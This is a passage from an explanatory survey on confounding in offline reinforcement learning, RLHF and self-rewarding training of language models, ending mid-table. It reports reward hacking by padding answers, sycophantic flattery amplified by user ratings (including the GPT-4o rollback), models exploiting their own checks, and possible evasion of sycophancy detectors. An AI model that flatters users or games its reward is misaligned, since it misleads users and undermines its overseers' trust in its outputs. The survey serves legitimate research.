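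Let F₁ be the average recovery rate if everyone gets the treatment and F₀ the rate if nobody does. Then

0.6 F₁ + 0.4 F₀ = 0.57

0.4 F₁ + 0.6 F₀ = 0.53

The solution is F₁ = 0.65 and F₀ = 0.45, which are the true rates.

Instrumental variable value iteration, the method of Liao et al., extends this to sequences of decisions. The next situation is x′ = F(x, a) + e, where x is the current situation, a is the action and e is a hidden cause that also influenced the recorded action. Since the instrument z is unrelated to e, every value of z gives an equation like the two above:

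E[F(x, a) | z] = E[x′ | z]

The algorithm first fits two functions against each other. One predicts the next situation. The other depends only on the instrument and measures where those predictions are too high or too low on average. The algorithm adjusts both in small steps until the instrument no longer predicts the errors. It then works backwards from the last period, adding the reward for each action to the expected value of the next situation.

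The amount of data it needs grows like H⁴/(μ⁴ε²), where H is the number of periods, μ measures the strength of the instrument and ε is the loss the learner will accept. An instrument half as strong therefore requires 16 times as much data.

Liao et al. motivate the method with about 180,000 records of mothers in Pennsylvania who had exactly two births between 1995 and 2009. The action is the choice between a high-level and a low-level neonatal unit, and the instrument is the difference in travel time to the nearest unit of each kind. The instrument would be invalid if families near large hospitals differed from other families in unrecorded ways that affect their babies' health.

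The method assumes that the rewards are known and that the hidden cause adds normally distributed noise to the next situation. It therefore corrects mistaken estimates of what an action leads to, whereas IV-Q-learning corrects for errors in the observed rewards.

### Evaluating a policy before anyone uses it

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would achieve from records of an old one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, do this by weighting the values of the instrument. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of nearby and distant patients who got the treatment, and π the share who would get it under the new policy. The weights are

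nearby: (π − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

distant: (p₁ − π) / (p₁ − p₀)

For a policy that treats everyone, the weights are 3 and −2, and the estimated recovery rate is 3 × 0.57 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.65. One weight is negative because the formula extrapolates from treatment rates of 40% and 60% to 100%. If distance changed the treatment rate by only 2 percentage points, from 49% to 51%, the weights would be 25.5 and −24.5, and small random errors in the recovery rates would make the estimate unreliable.

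Multiplying such weights over many periods would make the estimate very imprecise, so Xu and colleagues instead weight each situation by how much more often it would occur under the new policy than in the records. They combine these weights with an estimated Q-function. The combined estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the Q-function or the weights are correct. This also requires the learner to have correctly estimated how the instrument affects the action.

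The method requires that the hidden cause doesn't change the effect of the action. Suppose the treatment helped frail patients by 30 points and robust ones by 10, and distance affected only whether frail patients got it. The estimated benefit would then be 30 points, although the average benefit is 20.

Xu and colleagues apply the method to a short-video platform that advertises its app. The action is showing the advertisement, and the reward is a download. The hidden causes include rivals' bids and the advertisement the consumer sees if the platform's doesn't appear. The platform decided at random whether to bid for each opportunity, which makes the bid a good instrument. Exclusion is also plausible, although a losing bid might raise the price a rival pays and so affect which advertisements that rival can afford later.

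For privacy reasons, the researchers fitted a model to the platform's data and compared the methods in that simulation. The new method's estimates had almost no bias. Methods that ignored hidden causes greatly underestimated the policy's value, even with more data. But the simulation satisfied the new method's assumptions by construction, so the test can't confirm that the real platform does.

### Pessimism

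A learner that compares many policies may pick one that looks good only because the records contain few cases like it. Pessimism reduces this risk by judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. If one policy has an estimated recovery rate of 60%, give or take 3 points, and another has 65%, give or take 20, a pessimistic learner chooses the first, because its worst case is 57% and the second's is 45%.

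Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) combine this rule with an instrument in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*. They keep every value function that fits the instrument-based equations almost as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across these functions.

Let J be a policy's true value and L its worst-case value. If the true value function is among those they kept, the chosen policy's J is at least its L. Its L is at least that of the best policy, since the learner chose the highest. Therefore

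J(best) − J(chosen) ≤ J(best) − L(best)

The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best policy, so the records need to cover only that policy well. Fu and colleagues prove that, with N patients and T decisions for each, the loss shrinks at least as fast as log(NT)/√(NT). They let the action's effect vary with the hidden cause, but require that the instrument change the probability of treatment equally for everyone.

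Pessimism protects against sparse data but not against confounding. Without an instrument, a pessimistic learner at the hospital would still recommend treating nobody, because the records contain enough treated and untreated patients to make the misleading comparison precise. In a loop, pessimism can also slow learning, because a pessimistic learner, unlike a UCB algorithm, avoids unfamiliar options, and the next records then contain as little data about them as the last.

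### Instruments that affect the outcome directly

Often the only available instrument violates exclusion. *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (Miao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) considers a car lender whose annual percentage rate shifts the price of a loan but may also influence borrowers directly. Its method, PRINT, uses the instrument's effect on how much prices vary rather than its effect on the average price.

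In a simplified case, each extra euro reduces sales by 2 units, and a hidden influence on both prices and sales adds 3 to their covariance. At a low value of the instrument, prices have a variance of 1, so the covariance is −2 × 1 + 3 = 1. At a high value, the variance is 4 and the covariance is −2 × 4 + 3 = −5. The instrument's direct effect shifts all sales at a given value equally and doesn't enter either covariance. Comparing the two values gives

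(−5 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −2

which is the true effect. An instrument that moved only the average price would leave a zero in the denominator.

The hidden influence must be the same size at both values, and any private information the firm had when it set prices must be unrelated to how strongly customers react to them. That is plausible if the lender was responding to its funding costs.

The same paper gives an example that PRINT can't handle. Expected revenue is (4 + x + u)p − p², where p is the price, x is a recorded feature (0 or 1), and u is hidden demand (−1 or 1). The firm charged 3 when hidden demand was strong and 1 when it was weak. A learner that copies the price with the higher recorded revenue always charges 3 and earns 4.5 on average, while the best policy based on x earns 5.125. PRINT can't correct this because u determined the old prices and also changes how revenue responds to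 price.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

The hospital's records may contain signs of frailty. Suppose 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones fail a walking test. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same test result reduces the apparent harm from 10 points to 2, but the treatment still looks harmful because the test is an imperfect measure of frailty.

A second proxy shows how imperfect the first is. Suppose 70% of frail patients and 30% of robust ones were in hospital the year before. Among treated patients with an earlier stay, 74% fail the test and 45% recover. Among those without one, both rates are 58%. Calculated from unrounded figures, the recovery rate is 0.83 points lower for each additional point in the failure rate.

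Among treated patients, 68% fail the test, compared with 50% of all patients. Among untreated patients, 32% fail. Correcting for these differences gives the right recovery rate for both groups. It raises the treated patients' rate by 0.83 × 18 ≈ 15 points, from 50% to 65%, and lowers the untreated patients' rate by the same amount, from 60% to 45%.

The rule that converts the test result into a recovery rate is called a bridge function. It works here because the treatment doesn't affect the test, and the earlier stay is related to the test and to recovery only through frailty. The proxies must also distinguish all the kinds of patient that matter.

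Proxies are particularly useful when the hidden cause persists. Fu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues in their main method, assume that the hidden cause doesn't depend on the past given the current situation, which isn't true of frailty. Xu and colleagues suggest adding several past periods to the description of the situation or, if that isn't enough, using past and future observations as proxies alongside the instrument. If the hidden cause never changes and adds the same amount each period, Liao and colleagues mention a simpler solution, which is to remove it by subtracting one period's equation from the next.

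### Bounds on the strength of confounding

Without an instrument or good proxies, the learner can still calculate a range for a treatment's recovery rate. Half of the hospital's patients got the treatment, and half of those treated recovered. Nobody knows how many of the others would have recovered with it, so treating everyone could lead to any recovery rate from 25% to 75%.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding is. Suppose that, if they all received the same care, the patients the doctors treated and those they didn't would have recovery rates at most δ points apart. The effect of the treatment then lies between −10 − δ and −10 + δ, so we can conclude that it does harm only if δ is below 10. The true difference is 30. δ can't be calculated from the records, but doctors may be able to say whether 10 points is a realistic limit.

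Each step in a sequence of decisions can add to the uncertainty. Fu and colleagues cite work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou that limits how strong the confounding can be over an infinite horizon. They also cite work by Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues in which hidden causes affect only one decision.

If the range is too wide to be useful, the learner can imitate the earlier decision-maker. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) develops a method that uses each case's history to recover some of what that decision-maker knew. Even a crude imitation would help the hospital. If it treated a random half of its patients, 55% would recover, the same share as under the doctors, and the next records would be free of confounding.

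### Confounded records from another population

Records may also come from places unlike the one where the learner will use its policy. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines data sets that are each wrong in a different way.

Suppose a new hospital must decide on a treatment before the results of a blood test arrive. The treatment raises recovery by 20 points if the result is normal and lowers it by 10 if it is abnormal. An older hospital's patients respond in the same way, but only 20% of them have abnormal results, so the treatment helps by 14 points on average. A third hospital has the same mix of patients as the new one, with 80% abnormal results, but its different nursing care makes its recovery rates misleading. Taking the responses from the older hospital and the mix of patients from the third gives

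0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4

The new hospital should not use the treatment, although it was a good choice at the older one.

If the older hospital's records are confounded, instrumental variables can recover the responses. If the treatment also changes the test result, the third hospital's records need correcting too, and Liao and colleagues do this with proxies. They then choose the policy pessimistically. In one-step decisions with a fixed number of linear features, the loss shrinks like 1/√N for sample size N, the usual rate without confounding. They extend the method to Markov decision processes with normally distributed transitions.

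These guarantees depend on knowing which relationships are the same in which population, and the records alone are generally not enough to determine that. The instruments must also be informative enough to distinguish any two possible response functions. The method is designed for a given target population, so if the new policy changes which patients come to the hospital, the patient mix taken from the third hospital will no longer be right.

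## Language models trained on people's ratings of their answers, 2022 to 2026

A company that runs a chatbot can collect new data every day, and it usually learns from this data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If the company repeats the process, people compare answers from the newly trained model, so each round of training shapes the data for the next.

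Here the question is the situation, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy. The true reward is how good the answer is for the person who asked, and the observed reward is the reward model's score. The score can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what raters prefer, or because raters prefer answers that are worse for the person who asked. New comparisons can correct the first error but not the second.

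Most reward models assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% probability that a person will prefer the first, and if the first leads by one point, the probability is 73%. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the repeated version of RLHF dates from 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues adopted it because their reward model had seen too few very good answers to judge them reliably.

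### How length earns reward it doesn't deserve

Suppose an answer is worth one point for each useful fact, and raters judge this correctly. The short answers they see have 100 words and one useful fact, and the long ones have 300 words and three facts. The reward model measures length easily but can't tell a useful fact from padding. With length in hundreds of words, it learns to give each extra 100 words

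Cov(length, facts) / Var(length) = 1 point

This is the same omitted-variable bias as in the bonus example, but the omitted variable is facts instead of holidays. The estimated effect of length includes the effect of the facts that longer answers usually contain. A language model trained on these scores can therefore gain 2 points by adding 200 words of padding.

The next comparisons may correct the error. If half of the long answers are now padded and contain only one fact, long answers average one more fact than short ones instead of two more, and the credit for length falls by half. But if raters mistake padding for thoroughness, they will prefer the padded answers, and the new comparisons will confirm the old scores.

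Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer answers accounted for much of the reward that models gained in three settings. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that length still correlates with score in two newer reward models, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27. On a benchmark outside its training data, a correction meant to reduce the effect of length instead raised the first correlation to 0.44.

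Some of the correlation between length and reward is justified, because people often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two corrections that weakened it but also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the reward model's failure rate more than doubled. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can lead the language model to exploit another.

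*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) mentions a proposal to use instrumental variables to remove confounding from training on ratings. A company could create an instrument for length by padding some answers at random, just as a seller adds random shocks to its prices. The company could then learn how much padding raises ratings, but not whether raters are right to like it.

### How an error compounds over several rounds

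Companies usually limit how far training can change a model by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer y with score r(y) is proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × e^(βr(y))

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose flattering answers score g points more than all others. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βg). If βg is small and the reference model flatters in a share p of its answers, that share rises by about

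βg × p(1 − p)

Weak training therefore hardly affects a trait that the reference model almost never or almost always shows.

If βg is 0.5 and the model flatters in 20% of its answers at first (odds of 0.25), one round multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and raises the share to 29%. The effect of the next round depends on which model the company uses as its starting point and reference.

| Round | Starting from the last model | Starting from the original model |
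|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 53% | 29% |
| 4 | 65% | 29% |
| 5 | 75% | 29% |

If each round starts from the previous round's model, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.5 each time and the share approaches 100%. The airline's forecast also moved in equal steps, until it reached zero. If each round instead starts from the original model, the T-map is flat, so the share stays at 29% as long as the error in the reward stays the same.

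In this ideal case, the result depends on the reference model and not on the model from which training starts. A company that continued from the last model but still penalised distance from the original would also end up at 29%. But repeated training typically makes the last model the new reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how this carries errors into the next round, where they may grow.

The starting point also matters when the reward model improves. Suppose new comparisons halve its error in every round, so that βg is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, for a total of 1. Flattery levels off at 40% if the company starts each round from the previous model, because nothing reverses the earlier increases, but it returns to 20% if the company always starts from the original model.

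### An experiment with a built-in preference

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared the two starting points. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They first gave a small model a trait, such as a superstitious belief in luck. In each later round, they trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait.

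The trait grew under a wide range of settings when each round started from the previous round's model, and in some runs it reached an extreme. It mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large data set, and the growth stopped after the second round. Strong growth also had side effects that a company could watch for, such as much shorter sentences.

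This agrees with the arithmetic, but the experiment involved no people. Roe and colleagues built in the preference for newer answers, so their results can't show whether real users have it. They recommend limiting the number of rounds that build on one another.

### Four rounds with simulated raters

Wolf and colleagues also retrained the reward model in every round to see whether this prevents over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

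Their language model had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and trained the language model for 6,000 steps on the new reward model's scores. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and tested the results on 2,000 other instructions.

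| Carried over from earlier rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, the mean or minimum of all their scores, or an average of their parameters | Little difference between small reward models |
| Language model | Original model, last model, or a mixture of the last model and its own starting point | The original was the most reliable start |

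In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence as in Berk's theorem. By the fourth round, models that had restarted from the original each time kept a positive gold score even at such distances, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

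Keeping all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. This may be mainly because the reward model then had four times as much data by the last round. Training on a sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round, worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone. Old data had harmed Besbes and Zeevi's seller because the seller was fitting one straight line to different parts of a curve. A reward model is more flexible than a straight line and can presumably learn from old and new answers together.

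With the larger reward models, using the mean or minimum of their scores came close to the results from keeping all the comparisons. Combining scores this way requires running several reward models at once during training.

Starting each round from the last model gave the worst results. These models over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Models that learned from comparisons sampled in the same way, but restarted from the original model, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the loss of variety after long training. If a model always writes much the same answer, even a good reward model has few different answers to choose from. Starting from a mixture improved the average steadily but didn't fix the runs with the most severe over-optimisation.

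Wolf and colleagues also relate their loop to performative prediction. A small change in the reward model's scores can greatly change the answers. When it does, the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues generally fails, so retraining may not settle on a stable reward model.

The experiment shows how a loop can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts its raters' judgements. It can't show what happens when those judgements are themselves wrong, because it defines a good answer as one the gold model rates highly.

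### When raters share a state of mind

People who compare answers for a living may read distressing material for hours, under time pressure and with little support. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that this strain biases raters in the same direction, toward answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

If raters' moods pushed their choices in different directions, the effects would average out. A shared shift doesn't. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters under strain choose the comforting one with probability 65% instead of 50%. If 20% of all comparisons come from raters under strain, the comforting answer wins

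0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 53%

of the time, however many comparisons the company collects. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the comforting answer a lead of

ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 points

With a β of about 4, this small lead is enough to multiply the odds by e^0.5, as in the compounding example.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors. This makes the average shift of 3 points harder to measure but doesn't change it. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Checking the reward model against further comparisons from the same raters won't reveal the shift, because those comparisons contain it too.

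All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has yet shown that strain changes how people compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose first testing whether models are unusually comforting when users are in distress but not when they ask neutral questions. Such a pattern could also come from a company's deliberate choices or from other training data. To show that the raters' state caused it, researchers would need records of individual raters or a controlled experiment, such as one that assigned distressing material at random.

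### Raters who reward agreement

The evidence is better for a bias towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) likewise warns about confounding in data that companies collect from whatever users happen to ask.

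Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and rarer on the others.

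Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. If all such answers score g points too high, the penalty is g, and training doesn't change how often the model gives them. The correction requires a reliable way to detect this agreement, and a language model may learn to evade the detector during training. The researchers didn't test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

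### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, its chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

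OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

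Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a release, and it decided to trust the users. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was likely to favour the behaviour those ratings had rewarded in training.

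OpenAI's account documents how users' ratings affected the reward, how the reward affected the model's behaviour, and how users' approval affected the decision to release it. It doesn't document a second round, in which ratings of the flattering answers trained another model. The full release lasted only a few days. OpenAI also writes that its post-training starts from a pre-trained base model. This is closer to restarting than to continuing from the last model, although some of the example answers come from existing models. The account doesn't include how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, or how the model would have behaved without them.

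### Hearts at Meta and goblins at OpenAI

Meta has published figures on how training on users' reactions changes a model's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. They trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight this prediction was given in training, and randomly assigned users to them.

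| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. As the weight on hearts rose, helpfulness scores fell, and too much weight on hearts also led the model to end its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training could credit a farewell, as it could credit length, for whatever had pleased them earlier. Because Han and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the comparison shows that the training caused the extra hearts. They didn't train another model on those hearts.

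OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a model's own answers returned as training data. It traces why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had designed a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and in 76.2% of the data sets it checked, that reward favoured answers with these words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

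The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had also reused answers from training as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many mentions of the creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. They appeared more often in GPT-5.5's answers than in GPT-5.4's, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. A trait can therefore pass to later models through the examples, even if a company starts each round from a fresh model.

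OpenAI designed the reward in this case rather than deriving it from users' ratings. GPT-5.5 had also begun training before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward, so the account doesn't show how much of the increase came from the reused answers.

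## Language models that score their own answers, 2024 to 2026

Human ratings cost money, and few people could rate answers to a hard mathematical problem. If a problem comes with a correct answer, a program can check the model's answers against it, but most problems come without one. Some developers therefore let the model supply its own reward. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method in which a model answers the same problem 64 times and every answer that matches the most common one is rewarded as correct. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model's answers then determine the next rewards.

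Training a language model on answers it has scored itself can raise its test results a lot. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, this way in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 19% to 58%.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers two problems ten times each.

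| | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Problem B | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9 of 10 |

On problem A, the vote gives every sample the reward that an answer key would give. On problem B, six wrong samples get a reward and three correct ones get nothing. Only the last sample, which is wrong in its own way, gets the right reward of zero. In general, let m be the share of samples with the majority answer and t the share with the correct one. The share of wrong rewards is then

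0 if the majority is right

m + t if the majority is wrong

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, also consider a milder rule, in which each sample's reward is the share of samples that agree with it. This rule reduces the average reward error from 0.90 to 0.58 on problem B but raises it from 0 to 0.34 on problem A.

Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. A majority of 3 samples is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 samples only 2%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that extra samples remove only random sampling error. They add that detecting a wrong majority generally requires outside information, because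 a decisive wrong vote looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

### Why a confident mistake lasts

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training fully adapted the model to each vote, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by the same factor every time. The odds of flattery grew in the same way when each round started from the previous round's model. Suppose the factor is again 1.65, the wrong answer starts at 60%, and nine samples vote between two possible answers.

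| Updates towards the wrong answer | Share of wrong answers | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 27% |
| 1 | 71% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 0.3% |

At the start, the correct answer has a fair chance of winning a vote and becoming more likely, but after three updates it has almost none. Once all samples agree, they all get the same reward, so the model stops learning from that problem. Always giving the same wrong answer is therefore a fixed point. Real updates move the model only part of the way toward a single answer, but He and colleagues prove that it still ends up always giving the first majority answer, as long as that answer keeps winning.

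Researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems, using its own votes on the answers as the reward. At first it did as well as a model trained with verified answers. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Changing the settings only delayed the decline, and even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a similar experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem, although 1 was the correct answer to only about 2.4% of them. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00.

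Such a collapse requires errors to spread from one problem to others, which seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on. He and colleagues found no collapse within 600 steps when they used 128 problems or fewer, but they did with 512 or more. When they trained a model on 32 problems chosen because nearly every first vote was wrong, it became fully confident in its wrong answers but still improved on other tests. They suspect that training on so few problems changes the model only locally.

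Average scores can also hide losses on individual problems. When Lin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, its average score on 500 problems rose from 44% to 52%. But by their classification, the model got worse at 53.8% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.2% that it couldn't solve before. Most of the improvement came from answering more consistently on problems it already tended to get right. Qwen3-4B, which started out reliably right on 74% of problems, got worse at only 0.8% of them.

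### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan and colleagues measure three properties of the rewards, which the two problems in the first table can illustrate.

Reward noise is the average difference between the reward a sample gets and the reward it should get. It is 0 on problem A, 0.9 on problem B, and 0.45 overall.

Coupling is 1 minus the average difference between the reward a sample gets and the reward the model's vote would give it. When the model's vote sets the rewards, coupling is always 1. If an answer key set the rewards instead, coupling would be 1 on problem A, where the vote is right, and 0.1 on problem B, where it is wrong. High coupling is therefore harmful only when the vote is wrong.

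Skew compares rewards that are too low with rewards that are too high. Of the 20 samples, 9 are correct and 11 are incorrect, so if errors were equally likely for both, the ratio of too-low to too-high rewards would be 9 to 11, or 0.82. The actual ratio is 3 to 6, or 0.5. The skew is the difference, −0.32, and the minus sign means that the rewards lean towards being too high.

To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and added errors to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and training collapsed above a certain noise level. At a fixed noise level, accuracy was higher when more of the errors were under-rewards. Stronger coupling improved learning where the majority was right and worsened it where the majority was wrong.

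Over-reward does more harm than under-reward because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while under-reward only weakens the push towards the right one. Tan and colleagues tested this again by correcting some of the rewards in ordinary majority-vote training.

| Repaired rewards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
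| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows exists because a wrong majority answer is at least as common as the correct one, so there are more over-rewards to repair. This can't explain the result of the earlier experiment, where the total noise was the same.

### Letting several models vote

Tan and colleagues propose a correction, RLER, that trains several copies of a model on different problems and pools their answers. Suppose one copy gives the wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, while another gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct answer 60% of the time. On average, the wrong answer gets 40% and the correct answer 45%, so the pooled vote is correct.

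RLER then mixes the all-or-nothing reward with the milder one, relying more on the vote when the copies are confident. If the weight on the vote is simply the winner's share, 0.45, a correct sample gets

0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.70

and a sample with the most common wrong answer gets 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. The actual weight also takes into account how probable the copies found the words of their answers. When the vote is close, RLER trains on fewer of the samples that agree with the winner, which limits the damage if the winner is wrong. At the end, it merges the copies into one model.

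Tan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of competition problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems they generated. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct, out of 8 samples for the competition problems and 16 for arithmetic.

| Training | Competition, average | Competition, at least one | Arithmetic, average | Arithmetic, at least one |
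|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Best other self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Verified answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

On the competition problems, RLER scored 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) higher than the best other self-rewarding method and 1.4 points (3.6%) lower than training with verified answers. On arithmetic, it scored almost 22 points lower than training with verified answers, so the small gap on the competition problems doesn't mean that an ensemble can generally replace verified answers.

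The table also shows a drawback of self-rewarding. Before training, the small model found the correct answer to 89% of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts, but after majority-vote training it did so for only 60%. Training had removed many of the correct minority answers that could have won a later vote. RLER preserved more of these answers.

All the copies start from the same model, so they begin with the same mistakes. The joint vote was at first only 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy on the competition training problems. Its lead grew to 4.9 points partway through training and then shrank to 2.1. If all copies make the same mistake, RLER rewards it just as an ordinary vote would.

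Correcting a mistake that a model's answers share requires information from outside those answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and uses outside tools to check answers before the vote. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers obtained the correct answers to selected problems, which made collapse much less severe. He and colleagues also had a model check its own solutions to puzzles that require reaching a target number by arithmetic. Checking such a solution is far easier than finding one. The rewards became less accurate for a while as the model learned to exploit its own checks, but they then recovered and the model kept improving.

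### Stable but wrong

People who train models usually watch the training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from its training data or from output that earns a high reward. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can't reveal an error in the data or the reward. For example, if a learner should settle at 2 and each update moves it a tenth of the remaining distance, a constant error that adds 0.1 to every update makes it settle at 3 instead. At 3, the error cancels the movement back towards 2, so the updates stop and training looks finished.

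Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop, an image classifier and a language model. They first trained each one correctly, then introduced an error. Some errors were constant, and others were meant to depend on the learner. The table gives true performance before and after training with the error, for training periods of different lengths.

| Learner | Error | Before | After |
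|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1 point off every reward | 3,193 points | 1,862 to 2,250 points |
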